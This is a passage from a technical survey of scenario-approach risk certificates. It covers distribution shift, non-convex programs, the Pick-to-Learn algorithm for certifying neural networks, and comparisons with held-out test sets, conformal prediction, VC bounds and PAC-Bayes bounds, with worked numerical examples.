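*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies the new bound to a car park of electric vehicles. The manager uses the parked cars' batteries to store energy for a community of households that both produce and consume electricity, and buys from or sells to a retailer to make up the difference. The manager must plan these trades without knowing when cars will leave.

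Each data point covers the whole planning period and records the energy lost through departures and the total battery capacity at each time step. A schedule fails if, at any step, the losses exceed the amount it allows for or the stored energy exceeds the capacity. The manager can solve the relaxed program to accept some risk in return for more profit. Next month's drivers may behave differently from those in the records, so the manager adds μ/R to the certified risk.

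In their numerical study, Pantazis and colleagues set μ = 0.001 and used 500, 1,000 and 2,000 data points. They tried 30 radii between 0.003 and 0.25 and divided a total β of 10⁻⁵ equally among them. To test the bound, they created 40 shifted distributions, each scaled to lie within μ of the original, and measured how often the robust schedule failed on 10,000 new cases. Its average failure rate over the 40 distributions stayed below the bound at all three sample sizes. A schedule trained without perturbations failed more often, and at N = 2,000 its failure rate exceeded the level certified for the robust schedule, so a certificate for one schedule does not carry over to another.

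The test is easy to pass because the bound is meant to hold for the worst distribution within μ, and an average over 40 distributions can hide a bad one. The scaling also guaranteed that μ was correct, a guarantee that the manager of a real car park would not have.

### Where μ comes from

The main objection to the bound is that the user has to know μ, which cannot be determined from the training data because they come from P and contain no information about P′. Campi and colleagues assume that the user knows μ, as Yan and colleagues assume a known budget for drift. Pantazis and colleagues suggest setting μ from past variability and validation data, and leave updating it during operation to future work.

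Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, applied the bound to regions that should contain the future states of a moving system. They could calculate μ = 0.0243 because they had chosen both distributions. With that μ, R must be at least 0.243 to keep μ/R at or below 10%. They warn that μ/R can become large when the distribution shifts a lot, unless the user adjusts R.

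Estimating μ accurately from deployment data can take a very large sample. Two samples of 100 numbers from the same uniform distribution on [0, 1] are on average about 0.044 apart in Wasserstein distance, although the true distance is zero. Reducing this noise to 0.001, the value of μ in the first hull experiment, takes about 200,000 numbers in each sample, and far more for data with many components. Someone with that much deployment data could usually estimate the risk directly by counting how often the predictor fails on it.

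A more promising approach is to use matched pairs, repeating some real experiments in the simulator under the same conditions. The average gap between the real and simulated results estimates an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, because that distance is the smallest average gap over all possible pairings. The experiments must be representative of deployment. The average also needs a margin for sampling error, and part of β must cover the chance that this margin is too small.

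Without any such data, the user can calculate how large a shift μ their tolerated risk allows. The counts do not depend on μ, so once the h certificates hold, the smallest value of ε_up(k_A) + μ/R among the tested radii is a valid bound for every μ, with no loss of confidence. In the first hull experiment, a user who tolerates a risk of 30% can accept a shift of at least (0.30 − 0.165) · 0.023, or about 0.0031. The user then has to judge, from knowledge of the simulator, only whether its average error is below 0.0031.

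## Certifying neural networks and other non-convex learners

Most of the bounds so far require f to be convex in θ, which rules out neural networks, integer parameters, and problems such as planning a robot's path, which may pass an obstacle on either side but not through it. An upper bound on the risk still holds in these cases, but it is hard to find which data points to count, and a network trained in the usual way depends on all of them.

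### What breaks without convexity

The interval's constraints were Vs, and the region above a set of Vs has a single lowest point. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) uses upside-down Vs instead, each with its peak at a data point (p, q). The program looks for the lowest point (a, h), with a between 0 and 1, that lies on or above every upside-down V, so h ≥ q − |a − p| for every data point. The region that satisfies these constraints has several valleys.

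Take tents with tips at (0.2, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.5). The lowest allowed point is in the valley between the first two tents, at a = 0.45 and h = 0.25. The third tent is only 0.05 high there, so its constraint is inactive. But without that tent, the solution would move to a = 1, where h = 0. Removing an inactive constraint never moves the solution of a convex program, but it does here because the constraint rules out a better solution elsewhere.

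Removing either of the other tents also changes the solution, so three data points support it although θ has only two components. Adding more tents can raise this number further, and the dimension of θ does not limit it. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi illustrate a program in which removing any one of six constraints changes the solution in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (2018).

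The binomial sum can fail even when there is a cap on how many data points are needed to determine the solution. In another of Garatti and Campi's examples, each data point allows only the values of θ on one curve. The curves come from two equally likely families, and all pass through a common point. Two curves from the same family meet only there. Two curves from opposite families also cross at a point with a lower objective value, which no other curve passes through. Two data points are always enough to determine the solution, which suggests d = 2. With N = 2, the binomial sum then gives a risk of at most 90% with probability at least 81%. But the two curves come from opposite families half the time, and the risk is then 100%.

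### Counting with a support list

A support list is a subset of the data that gives the same solution as the whole data set. Removing any one of its points changes that solution. A non-convex program can have several support lists of different sizes, and the complexity k is the size of the smallest one.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi bounded the risk from the size of any support list. As in the analysis of a single count, the probability that the list has k points and the risk exceeds ε is at most C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−k). If ε(k) satisfies

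C(N, k) · (1 − ε(k))^(N−k) = β/N for k = 0, …, N − 1,

then the limits for all these values of k add up to β.

Garatti and Campi's 2024 theorem replaces ε(k) with the smaller one-sided function ε_up(k), which has weights β/N. The theorem requires the same three properties as the adversarial certificate, including that the solution stays the same when points it already handles are added. Exact minimisation with a fixed rule for ties has these properties even when the program is non-convex. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, a list of 6 points gives a risk bound of 5.4% under the 2018 formula and 3.1% under the new one. For a list of 11 points, the bounds are 7.7% and 4.0%.

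Garatti and Campi tested the theorem on 500 samples, each of 400 random tents. The complexity ranged from 1 to 9, which gives risk bounds from 3.6% to 7.4% at β = 0.0001, and every true risk lay below its bound. No lower bound is available at this level of generality, because a solution to a non-convex problem commonly has several support lists.

The 2018 formula remains useful for solvers that stop at a local optimum. Adding a data point that the solution already handles can make such a solver stop at a different local optimum, which violates the condition of the 2024 theorem. The 2018 formula only requires that the solution satisfy every training constraint and that the solver return the same solution when run on the support list alone.

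Finding the smallest support list may require trying every subset. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi suggest trying to remove the data points one at a time, as Scen-Opt also does, which needs less computation. One pass requires solving the problem N more times. If the resulting list is not the smallest, the bound is looser but still valid.

For neural networks, this procedure takes a lot of computation and usually gives no useful bound. A training set of 60,000 images would need 60,000 retrainings. Gradient descent uses every training point, so removing any one normally shifts the weights a little. The only support list is then the whole data set, and the bound is 100%.

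### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, change the training procedure so that the final predictor depends on few points. Their algorithm wraps around any learner and builds up a training subset T:

1. Start with an initial predictor and an empty T.
2. Test the current predictor on every data point outside T. If it handles all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the point with the largest f into T, train on T, and return to step 2.

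With probability at least 1 − β, the risk of the final predictor is at most ε_up(k), where k is the number of points in T at the end.

Pick-to-Learn works even on a learner that ordinarily uses every point. Suppose a learner returns the interval of half-width 4 around the average of the numbers it receives. For 3, 5, 8, 9 and 14 it returns [3.8, 11.8], which depends on all five numbers because removing any of them changes the average. Suppose Pick-to-Learn starts with the interval [4, 12]. The number farthest outside is 14, and training on 14 alone gives [10, 18]. The number farthest outside is now 3, and training on 14 and 3 gives [4.5, 12.5]. This interval contains 5, 8 and 9, so the algorithm stops with k = 2.

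The final interval contains neither 3 nor 14, the numbers it was trained on. The bound still holds because k counts every point in T, including any the predictor misses.

### Why preference holds

The bound on k comes from Campi and Garatti's compression theory, which requires the preference property: if the algorithm does not choose a subset, it must not choose that subset after data are added. Compare a run on some data set with a run on the same data plus one new point. Both runs pick the same points until the new point is the worst handled. If that never happens, they finish with the same T. If it does, the new point enters T and stays there, because the algorithm never removes points. In either case, the algorithm cannot choose a subset of the old data that it did not choose before. In the example, adding 13 changes T from {14, 3} to {14, 3, 13, 5}.

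The risk is at most the probability of change φ, which ε_up(k) bounds, because T changes whenever the final predictor fails on a new point. When the algorithm runs on T together with such a point, it either picks the point along the way, or reaches the same final predictor and picks the point then because the predictor fails on it.

A new point can change T without being a failure, because an early network may perform worse on it than on any other point while the final network handles it well. φ can therefore exceed the risk, so Pick-to-Learn gives no lower bound on the risk.

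The argument does not restrict the learner. The learner's output may depend on the order in which points entered T. The user can therefore start each round of training from the previous network, since the earlier points in T determine that network. If training involves random steps, the user can fix the seed in advance.

### Tests on digits and on a noisy curve

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti tested the algorithm on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 600 nodes to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They made 60 separate training sets of 1,000 images and got the best certificates by using half of each set to train the initial predictor, which left N = 500. At β = 0.035, the certified error averaged 14.3%, and the error on 10,000 fresh images averaged 7.2%. Ordinary training on all 1,000 images gave a matching error on fresh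 images. Lowering β to 0.001 raised the certified error to 16.3%.

A bound of 14.3% with N = 500 corresponds to about 47 picked points, or 9.4% of the data, which is a fair estimate of φ. So roughly two of the seven percentage points between 7.2% and 14.3% come from picked points that the final network would have handled anyway. The other five are the margin for sampling error, which would shrink with more data.

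They also fitted a small network, with one hidden layer of six nodes, to 200 noisy points around a sinc curve, and counted any error larger than 0.1 as a failure. With β = 0.035, the certified risk averaged 17.2% and the measured risk 6.4%. The noise was normal with standard deviation 0.05, so even the true curve fails on 4.6% of new points. The network was therefore close to the best possible, and the certified risk was much too high.

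### Stopping before every point is handled

The basic algorithm may keep adding points for a long time when the data cannot be fitted without error. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) lets the user stop earlier. The count used in ε_up is then the size of T plus the number of points outside T on which the final predictor still fails. With N = 500 and β = 0.0001, a T of 20 points and 4 remaining failures give a count of 24 and a bound of 10.5%. Stopping is better if handling those 4 failures would take another 30 points.

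The user can also run the algorithm to the end, record the count after every round and keep whichever network looks best. This requires a certificate for each of the N possible stopping points, so the user has to divide β by N. In the example, this raises the bound for a count of 24 from 10.5% to 12.5%.

In one application, they simulated 2,000 final states of an oscillator with an uncertain starting point and fitted a region meant to contain future final states, using 200 of the simulated states for the initial region. At β = 0.01, the bound on the probability that a future state falls outside the region averaged 3.4% over 20,000 repetitions, which corresponds to about 36 picked points.

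Others have adapted the algorithm to new settings. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) uses it for networks that learn tasks one after another. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses it for active learning, with an approximate ranking of the errors that conformal prediction calibrates.

### The formula itself has no slack

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that no better formula can shrink the margin for sampling error if preference is all the user knows about the learner.

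The worst-case example uses N uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The rule sorts them and keeps the smallest if it is below ε_up(0) + η, the next if it is below ε_up(1) + η, and so on, where η is a tiny positive number. It stops at the first number that is too large. This rule has the preference property. If it keeps k numbers and k is less than N, a new number changes the selection exactly when it falls below ε_up(k) + η. So φ equals ε_up(k) + η, which is just above its bound, and the certificate is false. As η shrinks to zero, the probability of keeping fewer than N numbers, and so of the certificate failing, tends to β, the maximum the theorem allows.

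Garatti and Campi found that accepting worse bounds for all other counts barely lowers the bound for one particular count. Tighter certificates therefore have to come from smaller subsets, more data, or extra knowledge about the problem.

### Certifying a convex program instead

Some non-convex problems contain a convex program that can supply the certificate. In a typical network, the hidden layers turn an input u into a list of features s(u), and the last layer computes ⟨w, s(u)⟩ + b. If the user trains the hidden layers and then freezes them, fitting w and b is the earlier support vector program with s(u) in place of u. The two-sided bounds then apply under their usual conditions. The adversarial certificate also applies, although testing whether the network handles a whole region A is still a non-convex search.

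Work in 2026 applied this approach to neural certificates of stochastic systems. A neural certificate is a network V whose values prove something about a system, for example that it will reach a target. Typically, V must fall by at least c between a state x and its successor x′. When V(x) = ⟨w, s(x)⟩, this condition is linear in w, so each sampled transition adds one linear constraint.

The hidden layers must be trained without the N points used to certify the last layer. Otherwise, removing a data point would change s as well as w, and the count would not reflect the change in s. The user therefore has to split the data or reuse hidden layers from another task.

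Another shortcut applies when the uncertainty is added to the constraint, so that f has the form g(θ) + δ, where g can be as complicated as a neural network. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, the 2026 paper with the warning about inactive constraints, bounds the risk in such problems using a simpler convex problem. When δ is a single number, for example, all N constraints reduce to g(θ) + t ≤ 0, where t is the largest δ in the sample. A new data point can break the constraint only if it exceeds t. The risk of the solution is therefore at most the risk of the threshold t, which solves a convex scenario program with d = 1.

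The required sample size is therefore the same as for a threshold, 180 points for a risk of 5% at β = 0.0001, whether θ has two components or a million. If δ has p components, each with its own constraint, t becomes a list of p maxima and d becomes p. The bound covers every θ with g(θ) + t ≤ 0, so the certificate holds even if the solver stops at a poor local optimum. The bound is loose when the solution leaves room to spare in some constraints. It does not cover ordinary prediction, where the network's output depends jointly on the input u and θ, so the two cannot be separated.

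### Cost and the definition of failure

Pick-to-Learn trains once for every point it picks, and each round also tests the network on all the remaining data. On a laptop, the MNIST runs with 1,000 images took about two minutes each, compared with five seconds for training once and testing on held-out images. The early rounds are fast because T is small. Adding R points per round instead of one cuts the number of rounds by a factor of R, and the theorem still holds. But batches can make T larger than necessary, because the worst R points often resemble one another.

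The method also needs a yes-or-no definition of failure. In classification, the obvious failure is a wrong label, and for regression or control the user can set a limit on the error or the cost. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues also certify several limits at once, as Carè and colleagues did. For a model that writes text, someone would have to supply a rule for whether an answer fails, and the prompts would have to be independent draws from the prompts the model will receive in use.

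*Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2024) removes the need for a threshold by bounding the average loss of networks trained with Pick-to-Learn. This bound is much looser. On MNIST, the certified average cross-entropy loss, which also penalises low confidence in the right answer, was 0.83, while the measured loss was 0.047.

### The largest certified models

The formula for ε_up does not involve the number of parameters, so it puts no limit on the size of the network. In practice, the number of points the learner needs limits the method. The largest examples come from the same three researchers, who in 2024 trained convolutional networks on pairs of digits and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

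Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a network without changing how it was trained. They train a second network with Pick-to-Learn, bound its error, and measure how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled data. The original network can be wrong only where the second is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the second network's error plus the probability of disagreement. All the certificates in the table use β = 0.01.

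| Model | Task | Certified error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Digit 0 or 8 | 1.04% | 0.25% |
| Convolutional network | Digit 4 or 9 | 2.53% | 0.77% |
| Convolutional network, via a second network | All ten digits | 3.90% | 0.50% |
| ResNet18, via a second network | CIFAR10 images, ten classes | 57.13% | 5.84% |
| DistilBERT | Positive or negative review | 13.91% | 5.60% |

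On the digit pairs, T contained 0.9% and 2.2% of the data, and the certificates are only slightly higher than these shares. The ResNet18 certificate is of little use because it guarantees only 43% accuracy, while the network is right about 94% of the time. Training a second ResNet18 on a random subset and testing it on the rest gave an error bound of 17.4%, compared with 57% for Pick-to-Learn, so here Pick-to-Learn's choice of subset made the certificate worse.

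The 13.9% certificate for DistilBERT is looser than it needs to be. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain picked 1,138 of 144,000 training reviews, in batches of 32, and stopped while the model still misclassified 4.7% of the rest. The 2023 theorem did not allow for remaining failures, so they used a general compression bound, which does not exploit preference. The 2025 rule counts both the 1,138 picked reviews and the roughly 6,750 misclassified ones, which together make up about 5.5% of the data. With so many data points, ε_up is close to that share. The certificate would be about 6%, provided that β also covers the choice among the runs and stopping points they compared.

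No Pick-to-Learn certificate appears to have been published for a language model larger than DistilBERT, or for any model's performance at generating text. In 2026, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain certified GPT-2, which is about twice the size of DistilBERT, on the same kind of review classification. But their certificate relies on a second model whose trained adjustments compress to about two kilobytes, not on a count of data points.

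## Choosing among models, and between this method and others

Most of the certificates so far concern one predictor, fitted with settings fixed in advance. In practice, the user tries many settings and keeps the one that looks best, and the certificate must account for that search. The user must also choose between the scenario approach and other ways to certify a predictor, such as a held-out test set, conformal prediction and the bounds of statistical learning theory.

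### The cost-risk plot

The penalty weight ρ in a relaxed program sets the trade between a cheap solution and a safe one. The theory doesn't say which trade to prefer, but it shows the user what each one costs:

1. Fix a list of values of ρ before looking at the data.
2. Solve the program for each value and record the cost c(θ*) and the complexity k.
3. Convert each k into a lower and an upper bound on the risk.
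4. Plot the cost and the risk interval side by side, and pick the solution beyond which small savings start to require large increases in risk.

In *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation*, Campi and Garatti (2020) fitted 60 bands to 2,000 noisy points around the sinc curve, combining 15 values of ρ, from 1 down to about 0.0008, with four widths σ of the Gaussian kernel, from 0.01 to 10. A small σ lets the centre line bend sharply, which narrows the band but raises k. To choose among the bands, they plotted cost against k/N, and σ = 1 gave the best trade-off between the two.

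With σ = 1 and ρ = 1, the band can miss at most one training point, so it is wide and has the lowest certified risk. Lowering ρ narrowed the band quickly at first, and the risk rose only moderately. Later, even a small saving in width brought a large rise in risk. Campi and Garatti stopped at ρ ≈ 0.01, which gives the band with k = 105 described earlier. Its cost, almost equal to the half-width, was 0.31. (Anyone repeating the experiment should note that the paper gives the Laplace noise a scale of 1. A band this narrow would then miss at least 73% of new points, whereas a scale of 0.1 fits the reported risk.)

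Planners can also accept more risk to reduce cost. *Data-Driven Robust Dynamic Wireless Charging Lane Planning with Tunable Profit–Risk Trade-off* (2026) concerns road lanes that charge electric vehicles as they drive. Raising the tolerated risk from 0.6% to 1.4% cut the total annualised cost by about 9%, from $12.1 million to $11.0 million.

Many users would choose ρ by cross-validation instead. They leave out a tenth of the data, fit to the rest, measure the failure rate on the omitted part, and average over ten rounds. Campi and Garatti object that this average is not a valid certificate for the final predictor, which is trained on all the data. The average can also be far from that predictor's true failure rate when leaving out a few points changes the solution a lot.

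### The price of choosing after looking

Trying many values of ρ weakens the guarantee, as trying many adversarial regions does. A user who compares 60 bands and picks an attractive one may be choosing it because its certificate is false and makes it look good, so the chosen certificate can be false with probability up to 60β.

The count k can also omit data points that affect which band the user chooses. A point well inside the chosen band doesn't count towards k, and deleting it leaves that band unchanged. But deleting it may alter a competing band enough to change the user's choice.

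The remedy is again to divide β, here by the number of candidates h. All h intervals then hold together, so any rule for choosing among them is safe. For the band with k = 105 and N = 2,000, keeping the total β at 0.0001 has this effect:

| Candidates | β for each | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| 60 | 1.7 · 10⁻⁶ | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.7% | 8.9% |

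The cost is small because the bounds depend on β only through its logarithm.

The list has to include every candidate the user might have tried, not only those solved. If a tuning program picks its next ρ from earlier results, β must cover every path it could have taken. The same applies to deciding when to stop collecting data. In the charging-lane study, the planners added scenarios until the certified risk fell below 1%, which happened at 600. A guarantee for the final plan needs a share of β for each sample size at which they might have stopped.

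### Several criteria at once

A classifier trained on 960 points with label 1 and 40 with label −1 can be certified as having a low overall risk and still be wrong about most of the rare class. Campi and Garatti sketch a separate certificate for each class, in which N is the number of training points in that class and k counts only points from that class. Suppose 10 of the 40 rare points lie on or beyond the boundary. At β = 0.0001, the upper bound on the error rate within the rare class is 62%, which is a reason to collect more data on that class.

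*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* covers problems where each criterion has its own data, as when several companies agree on a joint plan but each checks its own requirement against private records. Complexity is counted separately for each criterion, as the number of its data points whose removal changes the joint solution. The simplest certificate splits β among the criteria and bounds each risk separately. With two criteria, the pair of risks then lies in a rectangle.

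The rectangle includes the corner where both risks equal their upper bounds. The region from the 2026 theory excludes such corners. The proof divides β among samples of other sizes when there is one criterion, and among pairs of sample sizes when there are two. The user's choice of pairs affects the shape of the region. The paper illustrates this with 800 and 1,200 data points, counts of 120 and 80, and β = 10⁻⁵.

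If the two samples shrink in step, with sizes 799 and 1,199, then 798 and 1,198, and so on, the region is the set of risks v₁ and v₂ for which (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) is at least about 0.72. This limits v₁ + v₂ to about 30%. The rectangle allows 22.5% for the first risk and 11.2% for the second, about 34% in all. The sum bounds the joint risk, which is the probability that a new case breaks at least one requirement.

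The same region gives a looser bound on each individual risk, since it allows the first to reach 28% if the second is zero. For someone who cares about the individual risks, the better choice is therefore the rectangle or a rectangle with blunted corners, which the paper obtains from a different set of pairs. The user must choose the shape before seeing the counts. The paper also derives bounds on the joint risk that remain informative however many criteria there are.

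Independence between criteria is hardly worth assuming when the risks are small, because it barely improves the bound. For independent outputs, Calafiore multiplies the probabilities of success instead of adding the risks. Ten thresholds with a risk of 0.5% each then have a joint risk of at most 4.89% instead of 5%.

### A held-out test set

The simplest alternative is to hold some data out of training and count the predictor's failures on them. If it fails on r of n test points, the upper bound on its risk is the ε at which a coin with probability ε of heads would give r or fewer heads in n tosses with probability β. This bound holds for any predictor and any training method.

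Suppose there are 500 data points and β = 0.0001. The user can train on all of them and count, or train on 250 and test on the other 250.

| Use of the 500 points | Observed | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all | k = 7 | 5.5% |
| Train on 250, test on 250 | no test failures | 3.6% |
| Train on 250, test on 250 | 2 test failures | 5.4% |
| Train on 250, test on 250 | 7 test failures | 8.9% |

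The test set does better if it produces almost no failures, but that is unlikely here. If a predictor always has exactly seven support constraints, its average risk is 7/501, or 1.4%, after training on 500 points, and 7/251, or 2.8%, after training on 250. Testing on the other 250 points therefore produces about seven failures on average. There are none only if all seven support constraints of the full data set fall in the training half, which has a probability of 0.7%. The probability of two failures or fewer is about 9%.

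Other splits don't help much. With 400 training points and 100 test points, the certified upper bound on the risk can't be lower than 8.8%, even if the predictor makes no test errors.

Campi and Garatti say that using all the data for training only moderately reduces what can be learned from the data about the risk. In the same example, if 500 fresh test points were available in addition to the training data and the predictor failed on seven of them, the bound would be 4.5%. Counting seven points in the training set gives 5.5%. Reusing the training data therefore raises the bound by about one percentage point, while adding the test set would double the amount of data.

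The advantage shrinks when the count is a large share of the data. With k = 67, the scenario bound is 21.8%. If the predictor trained on half the data has a similar risk, it will fail on about 33 of the 250 test points, which gives a test-set bound of 22.7%. The remaining benefit of the scenario approach is that its predictor has trained on twice as much data.

There are three situations in which a test set is the better choice.

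- **Data are plentiful.** Holding back 10,000 of 100,000 points barely affects the fit, and 100 failures among them certify a risk of 1.4%.
- **The theory doesn't cover the learner, or covers it badly.** For the ResNet18 image classifier in the previous section, a random split gave a much lower certified error than Pick-to-Learn.
- **The assumptions behind the count are in doubt.** A test set is unaffected by degenerate solutions, ties, rounding error in the solver and local optima. It still requires independent draws from the distribution the predictor will meet, which means holding out whole groups when the records come in groups.

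A test set can also come from the place where the predictor will work, in which case it certifies the deployment risk directly.

Reusing a test set to choose among predictors, however, loosens the bound. If the user compares 60 predictors on the same 250 test points and keeps the best, they again have to split β across all 60. The bound for a predictor with no failures then rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. Many users therefore set aside a third portion of data for one final check, which leaves even less for training.

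### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to choose the size of a prediction region, whereas a test set measures the risk of a region that the user has already fixed. For a model that predicts a number, the user takes n calibration points not used in training, computes the model's error on each, and sorts the errors. The region for a new input is the model's prediction plus or minus a threshold q, where q is one of the sorted errors. The error is one example of a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a data point fits the model. The method works with any such score and any model.

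O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) showed in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that choosing q amounts to solving the one-variable threshold program after discarding the r largest errors. The earlier results on discarded points hold with equality for this program and give two different guarantees.

The standard conformal guarantee concerns the average risk over calibration sets, which is (r + 1)/(n + 1). The user picks the largest r that keeps this fraction at or below the target. With n = 250 and a target of 5%, r is 11 and the average risk is 12/251, or 4.8%.

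The other guarantee holds for nearly all calibration sets, just as scenario certificates hold for nearly all training sets. Over calibration sets, the risk follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r. With r = 11, it exceeds 5% for about 40% of calibration sets. To bring that share below β = 0.0001, the user can discard only the largest error. This widens the region, but the user no longer has to rely on getting a typical calibration set.

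| Guarantee with 250 calibration points | Errors discarded | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk at most 5% | 11 | 4.8% |
| Risk at most 5% for all but 0.01% of calibration sets | 1 | 0.8% |

The average is enough for someone who recalibrates often, because good and bad calibration sets balance out over time. Someone who calibrates once and uses the region for years needs the stronger guarantee, which is worth computing from the exact formula. A simpler formula in the literature adds √(ln(1/β)/2n) to the target coverage. In this example, that raises the target from 95% to 108.6%, so no threshold qualifies.

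O'Sullivan and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from conformal prediction to the scenario approach. They took a fully supported scenario program and used the value of f at the solution as the score. The conformal region then contains exactly the data points that the solution handles, and the average conformal guarantee becomes Calafiore and Campi's bound d/(N + 1). They warn that an earlier attempt to connect the two theories let the number of discarded points depend on the sample, although the theorem requires the user to fix that number in advance.

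Conformal prediction and the scenario approach differ mainly in how they use data. Conformal prediction holds back some data for calibration, which lets it work with any model. The scenario approach trains on all the data and derives the distribution of the risk from the structure of the optimisation problem. The average conformal guarantee also assumes slightly less about the data. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws.

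### Conformal certificates under attack

Conformal methods also offer certificates against adversarial perturbation, and they work for large neural networks on which nobody can count support constraints. One starting point is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a label wins a share p of the votes, then moving the input by a distance of up to r leaves that label with a share of at least

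Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, a label that wins more than 61% of the votes keeps its majority wherever the adversary moves the input. This guarantee covers each input separately, but estimating p takes about 2,000 runs of the network for every image.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of that work with a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's confidence in its top label exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the test approves an input whose predicted label the adversary has changed. They set the threshold on held-out images, which need no labels, and allow for the worst perturbation within distance r, so that the average rate of false approvals is at most a level the user chooses.

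On ImageNet photographs with r = 0.14 and an allowed rate of 5%, the results were:

| Method | Share of images certified | Network runs for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 1 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing for images it rejects | 72.4% | 779 on average |

Each method also needs 50 runs to choose the label. The error rate of the cheap test was 2.3%, well within the allowed 5%.

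Unlike the adversarial risk bound of Campi and colleagues, this conformal certificate concerns only whether an adversary can change the label, so a prediction that is wrong from the start and stays the same doesn't count as a failure. It also holds only on average over calibration sets, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the rate for a particular set can exceed the limit. The scenario certificate gives a stronger guarantee for a convex predictor with scarce data, but the conformal certificate is more practical for a large image classifier.

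### Vapnik–Chervonenkis bounds

Statistical learning theory offers bounds that need no held-out data. The oldest kind depends on the capacity of the whole class of predictors from which the learner chooses. One measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that members of the class can split in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither of two numbers, but cannot contain the outer two of three numbers without the middle one.

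For a class of VC dimension D, a standard bound on the risk of any predictor that handles all N training points is

(2/N) · [D · log₂(2eN/D) + log₂(2/β)].

With N = 500 and β = 0.0001, the VC bound on the interval's risk is 14%, while the exact formula for the shortest interval gives 2.3%. A test set of 250 points would produce about two failures on average and certify 5.4%, so the VC bound is much weaker than the other two.

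The VC bound is loose because it covers every interval that contains the data, however it was chosen, whereas the scenario bound covers only the solution that the program returns. Campi and Garatti give this as one reason their results are tight. Covering the whole class helps when nobody knows how the learner chose its predictor, but the class must have a finite VC dimension. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel can separate distinct points however they are labelled, so its VC dimension is infinite and the bound is useless.

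Sample compression bounds lie between the two, because they depend on how many data points are needed to rebuild the solution. Campi and Garatti compared their scenario bounds with a 2005 compression bound that does not use preference. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, if 20 points are needed to rebuild the solution and it violates another 50, the scenario interval for the risk is 3.6% to 12%, while the older upper bound is 29.9%. *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2024) covers all three families of bounds for support vector machines.

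### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are the main tool for neural networks certified on their own training data. They apply to a randomised predictor, which draws its parameters afresh for each prediction. The user fixes a probability distribution over parameters, called the prior, without looking at the certifying data. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL between them, which measures how far training has moved away from the prior. If the randomised predictor makes no training errors, its average risk is at most

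1 − exp(−[KL + ln(2√N/β)]/N).

With N = 500 and β = 0.0001, the bound is 2.6% if training leaves the prior unchanged and 6.4% if KL is 20. It matches the scenario bound for k = 7, which is 5.5%, when KL is about 15. Two Gaussian distributions with the same spread have a KL of 15 when their centres are about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Training can easily move a network with many weights much farther than that from a prior chosen without the data.

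*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) applies the method to a network trained in the ordinary way on 55,000 MNIST images to near-perfect accuracy. A second optimisation then looked for random perturbations of the weights that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. The resulting certificate applies to the network with perturbed weights, not to the original network.

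Later work gets tighter bounds by training the prior on part of the data. That part can no longer certify anything, so the method gives up its main advantage over a test set. The remaining data could simply test the network at the centre of the prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares the two uses of the same data on 11 tasks at β = 0.035. Four of them are:

| Task | Certifying points | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound | Measured error |
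|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR, 13-layer network | 30,000 | 21.3% | 19.7% | 19.1% |

The test-set bound was lower on ten of the 11 tasks, all but Electricity. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a predictor that has learned from all the data, which may be better than the one at the centre of the prior. But someone who only needs to bound the risk of a trained network will usually get a lower bound from the test set.

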